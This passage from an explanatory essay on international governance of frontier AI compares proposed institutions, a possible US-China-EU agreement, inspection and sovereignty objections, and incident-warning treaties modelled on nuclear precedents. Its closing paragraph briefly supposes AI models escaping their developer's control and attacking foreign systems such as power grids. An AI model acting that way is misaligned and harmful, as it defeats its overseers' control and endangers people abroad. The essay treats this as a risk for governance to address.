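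A sound national system can fail too. The US Federal Aviation Administration would surely have passed an audit in 2018, when it let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

### Four institutions in Ho et al.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) compares a wider set of options, describing four institutions and the problems each would face.

| Institution | Its job | Comparable body | Main difficulties |
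|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | The UN's climate panel | Little settled science; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help states follow them and perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO and the IAEA | Technology that changes faster than standards; states that refuse to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
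| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers and computing power for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Drawing researchers away from developers; getting access to their models |

Of the four bodies, only the governance organisation might carry out inspections or find a breach. Its inspectors could examine developers, as the IAEA examines nuclear sites, or regulators, as ICAO does, and its members would have to decide how to respond to any breach. The other three would produce knowledge or share technology, and a state that ignored them would face no penalty.

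The UN's scientific panel already does much of the commission's job, and WAICO has taken on part of the collaborative's. Neither has anything to offer a state in return for accepting inspection. The IAEA does, because it also helps countries use nuclear technology for power and medicine. An AI body could offer computing power or access to advanced models to countries that accepted its rules. Such help has risks. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

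### The argument for an international authority

1. Some of the worst harms from frontier models would cross borders.
2. No state can restrain foreign developers by itself.
3. The leading states would accept limits if each knew that its rivals were keeping to them.
4. Only a shared international body can give them that knowledge.

The first premise is easy to accept for engineered diseases and for agents that break into foreign computers. It does not cover most everyday harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, so it supports a body with a narrow remit.

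Rosenbacke and colleagues endorse the second premise when they write that countries, like companies, can slow themselves but not one another. This is a little too strong, because American chip controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train large models, and the EU can set conditions for selling in its market. But nobody has comparable power over the United States, and most countries have none over anyone.

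There is less evidence for the third premise. As with a pause between companies, it holds only if both governments think racing ahead is dangerous even for the winner. But in September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's longer version of the Bessent story. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei has called the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely. A serious accident could change both governments' minds quickly.

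The fourth premise is false as it stands, because rivals can check on each other without a shared body. In 1987, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles and let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah and American inspectors beside a factory in Votkinsk, with no international agency involved. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The advantage of a shared body is that third countries can also rely on its findings.

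### Objections and replies

The American objection is that foreign officials should not be able to limit a technology when Congress has decided not to, because that would violate sovereignty, the right of a state to govern itself. The usual reply is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it joins a treaty, and that it can normally leave. The United States has already let international inspectors into private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, a 1998 American law allows the president to refuse a surprise inspection on national security grounds. A similar clause might get an AI treaty through the Senate, but a president could use it to shield every frontier laboratory.

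Rivals also worry about what inspectors would learn. Anthropic restricted what even METR could publish, and it would show a Chinese inspector far less. A treaty could reduce this problem by having inspectors check only one narrow claim, such as that no training run exceeded an agreed size. They might do this from the chips' records without seeing the model, provided the owner could not falsify those records.

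Commercial rivalry makes AI harder to limit than missiles. The missiles the superpowers destroyed earned nothing, whereas a frontier model earns billions and its owner's competitors would gladly take its customers. States are therefore more likely to agree on limits that cost little revenue, such as a ban on releasing models that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. They are less likely to agree to limit the pace of development, because that would cost the companies and their countries a great deal.

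The last objection is that international officials answer to nobody in particular. Governments appoint them, voters rarely know their names, and courts usually cannot hear claims against them. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed almost 10,000 people. When victims sued, American courts dismissed the case because the UN has legal immunity. An inspectorate that leaked a model's weights might have the same protection. States could write a compensation fund and an independent claims tribunal into the treaty, and they would have good reason to, because their own companies could be among the victims.

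### An agreement between two or three states

A deal between the United States and China would avoid much of this difficulty, because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Suppose, using invented figures, that American developers cause 65 out of 100 units of catastrophic risk, Chinese developers 30 and everyone else 5. An agreement that halved the risk from its members would remove 50 units if every country joined, and 47.5 units, or 95% as much, if only those two did.

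That share would fall as the technology spread. If other countries' developers came to cause 25 of the 100 units, perhaps by building on published weights, the same agreement would remove 37.5 units, or three-quarters of what a world treaty could. The agreement would therefore have to limit publication of the most dangerous models' weights, and Chinese companies, which publish the best downloadable models, would lose more from those limits than American ones.

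The EU would probably be the most useful third member, even though its own developers are behind. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the members could make sales of chips and equipment conditional on inspection. The EU's AI Office could also examine models for the group.

Countries outside such an agreement could object that they had no say in it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", Xinhua reports. A small group could reasonably limit its own members' training runs without asking anyone else. It would have a much weaker claim to decide which other countries may buy chips, unless it offered them something in return, such as access to models or a share in the inspections.

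The existing arrangement between the United States and China is far more modest. Stan notes that the White House has not explained what counts as an incident, and public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Either government could therefore decide that its own accident did not qualify. A third country would have no right to a warning, even if one of its hospitals was under attack.

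Nuclear accidents offer a precedent for a wider duty to warn. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 two days after the explosion, when workers at a Swedish power station had already detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to notify the IAEA and any country that an accident may affect. An AI version could require governments to report models that had escaped their developer's control or attacked systems abroad. The United States and China would have to concede less than under the other designs, because no country would have to slow AI development or admit foreign inspectors. But while Sweden could measure the radiation itself, a country might never discover that a foreign model had caused its power grid to fail. Governments would therefore also need to protect company employees who reported incidents that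 their own state had kept secret.
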